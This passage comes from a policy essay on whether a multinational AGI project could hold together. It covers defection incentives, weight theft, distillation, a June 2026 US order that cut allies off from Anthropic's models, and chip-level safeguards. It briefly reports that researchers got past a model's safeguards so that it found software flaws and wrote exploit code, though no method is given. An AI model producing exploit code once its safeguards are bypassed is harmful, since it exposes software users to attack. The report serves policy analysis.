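A member's d reflects both its impatience and the chance that the project will still matter next year. Suppose a government values next year's money at 95 per cent of this year's and thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that it will still need its partners by then. Its d is about 0.90, and it resists a prize of up to $93 billion. If it comes to believe that AGI has an even chance of ending that need within a year, its d falls to 0.475 and it resists only $9 billion. A known end date is worse. Members have no later benefits to lose in the final year, so each takes what it can. Because everyone can foresee this, they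 have nothing to protect in the year before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the bargain fails from the start.

Real partners sometimes forgive, and they can also retaliate through trade or defence. But the formula helps explain why Intelsat was easy to hold together. The Americans could have taken over its satellites, but these were of little use without the other members' ground stations, so G was close to zero.

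*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) uses a simpler model for an AI agreement between two powers. Cooperation is worth 1 to each. A country that breaks the agreement starts a race, and winning is worth U. With probability P, the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a great war or the loss of control over AI, and both countries get nothing. Otherwise, the country that broke the agreement wins with probability W. A country does better by cooperating if U × (1 − P) × W is less than 1.

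With U, the value of winning, at 1.5 and P at 0.1, the country needs a better than 74 per cent chance of winning for breaking the agreement to be worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie think inspectors could probably detect violations quickly enough to keep the odds below that. If U is 2, however, a 56 per cent chance is enough. They also treat losing the race as no better than the catastrophe, which they concede can make breaking the agreement look less tempting than it would be.

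Their model also helps explain why a leading country might insist on more than equal terms. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, compared with 1 for an equal partnership. To get it to join, the others would have to make membership at least 8 per cent more valuable to it, or persuade it that a race has more than a one in six chance of ending in catastrophe. The 52 per cent of the votes that MacAskill would give the United States can be read as a way of making membership more valuable to it.

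### What changes when the product is a file

A member can copy weights without the others noticing. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A member that had paid 2 per cent of a trillion-dollar training run could leave with a file that cost its partners $980 billion. The file would be worth much less than that to a small member without the compute to exploit it, so the temptation is greatest for a member that already has large data centres.

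Keeping the weights secret only partly solves the problem, because a developer with ordinary user access can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. One American official thought it was the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The EU could give Galileo's open signal to everyone because receiving it doesn't teach anyone to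 build a satellite, but an AI project that sells access to its model also lets users copy some of the model's ability.

Better algorithms weaken any ban based on compute. MacAskill would forbid members to train models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations outside the project. But the fast scenario in his Forethought note allows for algorithms that become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A model that needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations today would then need 10<sup>22</sup>, and a single chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second could perform those in about four months. The project could keep lowering its limit, but each cut would bring more ordinary computing under its control. Aarne and Petrie add that a state with more compute can use it to run AI systems that search for better algorithms, so equal limits on training would not keep states equal.

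A joint AI project may also have to make decisions in days. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a project run by the American government alone. Its technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American intelligence system set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for such a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A joint project would have to send the same warning to nine capitals and get most of them to agree on what to do. It could make this easier by letting a few members order a pause at once and requiring the larger majority only to restart. Intelsat's founders did the reverse for their first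 system, lowering the threshold for going ahead once sixty days had passed.

If the American lead grows as AI systems help to build better ones, a promise to renegotiate later becomes hard to trust. Suppose the leader's b is 10 and its d is 0.9, so it would break the bargain only for a prize above 90. Breaking it would gain the leader 50 this year and 100 in any later year. The leader will not break it this year, because next year's benefit and larger prize are together worth 99 today, but it will break it next year. Until then it will pay its contributions and attend the meetings, so its early good behaviour would tell its partners little.

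Finally, private companies already hold the technology. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), nearly as much as MacAskill expects the project's largest training run to cost. If the project hired one company as its contractor, the others would keep their weights, staff and data centres, but the ban on outside training would require them to give up their most valuable work.

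### What the allies can withhold

The allies' strongest protection is their place in the chip supply chain. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that controlling a supply-chain bottleneck would be valuable to middle powers in almost all of the four futures they sketch. MacAskill adds that allies could buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in a joint project.

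Withholding supplies is a slow way to apply pressure, however. If the Dutch government stopped exports of chip-making machines tomorrow, American data centres would keep running and the shortage would take months or years to hurt, while the Netherlands would lose sales from the first day. Washington can also retaliate, since American firms design most of the chips that an allied project would need. In The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models*, Anton Leicht asks whether a government that refuses its allies a model would let them buy enough chips to train their own.

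In the formula, the allies' control over chips raises the yearly benefit the United States gets from cooperating, but it does little to reduce the prize for a leader that already has enough chips and thinks it needs only another year.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its model Mythos to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They were to use it to repair their own systems. In early June Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen countries. It also offered the model to the EU after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to its selected partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public.

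Researchers at Amazon, which has a large stake in Anthropic, found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, which let the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly alerted the Trump administration. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

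The two sides disagree about what led to the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that he refused. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several older and weaker models could find the same flaws. The Economist suspects that the administration's main target was Anthropic, after months of quarrelling between them, and that foreigners may have been affected only incidentally. If so, the allies lost access because of a dispute within America that did not involve them.

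The order made no exception for close allies such as Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, all founders in MacAskill's plan. It also shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports. At the G7 summit in France that week, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

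The American government eased its controls in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request.

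Anthropic had also made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but blocked harmless requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models, and staff and compute for testing them.

It is hard to tell why Washington changed its mind. Anthropic was negotiating throughout, and more than 100 American and allied security experts signed a letter against the order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Reports describe allies lobbying and complaining but mention no threat to withhold chips or machines. Helen Toner of Georgetown University predicted that the policy could not last because American AI companies employ so many foreigners. But the government exempted those employees while most foreign governments and firms were still locked out, so the companies' dependence on foreign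 staff protected the staff but not their home countries.

The allies were customers of a private company and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, generally had no contractual remedy. Members of a joint project would have a treaty and votes. That might have made a difference, but Turkey had a signed agreement in the F-35 programme and was still subject to American export law. Members of an AI project would need a clause that put its models beyond the reach of national export controls, and they would still depend on the host state to obey it.

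Cutting off allies eventually hurts the country that does it. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, until 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that even after that, the possibility of being denied GPS was enough to make allies and rivals build their own systems. They expect repeated coercion over AI to drive countries away in the same way. But replacing a frontier model would be much harder for a middle power than replacing GPS was for the EU, so a middle power may resent its dependence for years without being able to leave.

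### Divided weights, shared switches and scattered data centres

MacAskill's three safeguards are meant mainly to restrain the United States. Cryptographers already know how to divide a key among nine founders so that any six can recover it. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member gets one other point on the line. Any two members can draw the line and find the key. One member alone learns nothing about the key, because lines of every slope pass through its point. To require six members, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

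This would protect a stored file from theft by any five members. But chips need readable weights to run or train a model, so the founders would have to unlock the weights for everyday use, probably by approving weeks or months of use at a time. During that period, whoever ran the data centre could try to copy the weights from the machines.

To prevent this, the chips would have to protect the model's weights. Aarne and Petrie propose attaching to each AI chip a tamper-resistant processor that enforces agreed rules about what the chip may do. Members could then run the project's model on their own chips but could not extract its weights. The project could not take the model back, which would protect members from a repeat of June 2026.

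The device is still a proposal. Aarne and Petrie think commercial security chips would often not be secure enough against determined governments, and governments would also have to trust the design. They mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Rival blocs could address this by each building a processor for the chip, which would lock down if the processors' outputs differed.

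Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. But stealing a model may take only one compromised device, which they would have a 0.1 per cent chance of testing. They would therefore have to rely on other precautions, such as cameras in the factory and the random assignment of devices to customers.

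The shared off-switches would let the other founders stop a member that had seized a data centre from using it. The member could disconnect an ordinary switch on the premises, so the chips would instead need a licence that the founders renewed regularly, and would stop working without it. If a licence lasted a month, the member could keep using the chips for up to a month after the seizure. Shorter licences would reduce that time but make accidental shutdowns more likely.

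The risk of a wrongful shutdown depends on how many founders must act together, which MacAskill leaves open. Suppose each of the nine had a 2 per cent chance a year of shutting the project down for a bad reason, independently of the others. If one founder could do it alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 17 per cent in a year and 60 per cent over five years. If three had to act together, it would be below 0.1 per cent a year. Under that rule, the United States would have to win over or intimidate six of the other eight to keep a seized data centre running, which is difficult but not impossible for a country that several of them rely on for defence.

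Aarne and Petrie expect that states would rarely use such a veto, but that it would let members who had fallen behind press the leader to slow down or share its technology. They also suggest that chips without a current licence could still run a small set of permitted uses, so that a dispute would stop frontier research but not hospitals or banks. They say this would be technically very hard to build at first.

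Distributing the data centres would limit what any one country could gain by seizing those on its territory. Under MacAskill's even split, if the United States did this, the other founders would still have half of the project's compute. But members would have to pay for secure sites in several countries, and nobody has shown that distant sites can train a frontier-scale model together efficiently. One difficulty appeared in Project Tapestry's small test, where the model got worse when the sites merged their work less often. More host countries could also leak or seize something, so protecting the project from its largest member would require trusting the others more.

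A more serious gap is that the safeguards cover only the project's own chips and files. The contractor would probably be an American company, and its engineers would know how the model was made. The American government could order the company to build a successor in private data centres, where the founders would have no switches and no share of the weights.

Members would therefore have to verify that nobody was training a large model elsewhere. Chips could issue cryptographic certificates of the work they had done. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), such a certificate is only as useful as the authority that checks it, and coalition members could set up one authority and accept each other's certificates. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Penalties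 would still depend on states acting together, for instance by cutting off chip exports. If the violator were the United States, the same few allies would have to impose them.

### Why members might stay

Most members would do better to stay, even without elaborate hardware. They would have little compute of their own and would need next year's model, so their b would be large and their G modest. The F-35's buyers are in a similar position. That kind of stability is little evidence that the terms are fair, and a project could hold together this way while Washington made nearly all the decisions.

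The United States would also have reasons to stay, beyond the shared costs and secure chip supply that might lead it to join. Leaders who took the dangers of a race seriously might not want to win it. With U at 1.5 in Aarne and Petrie's model, a country certain to win would do better by cooperating if the chance of a catastrophe were above one in three. Leaders who put the chance at 5 or 10 per cent would need other reasons to stay.

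The members could also limit what a government would gain by seizing its local data centres. Aarne and Petrie consider a rule that nobody may use a new model until the other members have it on their own protected chips. The government would then gain compute but no lead in ability. They think states would more likely enforce the rule on each other than build it into the chips, which would be technically difficult. The partners could then check at each release whether the leader was following the rule.

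### Why the leader might not

The United States is the only member for which G could be enormous. It would host half of the project's compute, have legal power over the contractor, and have the world's largest private AI industry outside the project. Its allies would respond mainly by restricting the supply of new chips, which would be too slow if AI systems were improving one another within months.

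Hardware that could slow a seizure would have to be in place before there was anything worth seizing. Aarne and Petrie think that governments could introduce a basic version fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer. A hurried treaty would probably leave the chips as they were and rely on promises in the meantime, so the allies would be paying during the years when they had the least protection.

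American leaders who expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, might be the most willing to sign, as MacAskill thinks. But they would also expect enormous gains and need partners only briefly, so they would have the most reason to break the agreement.
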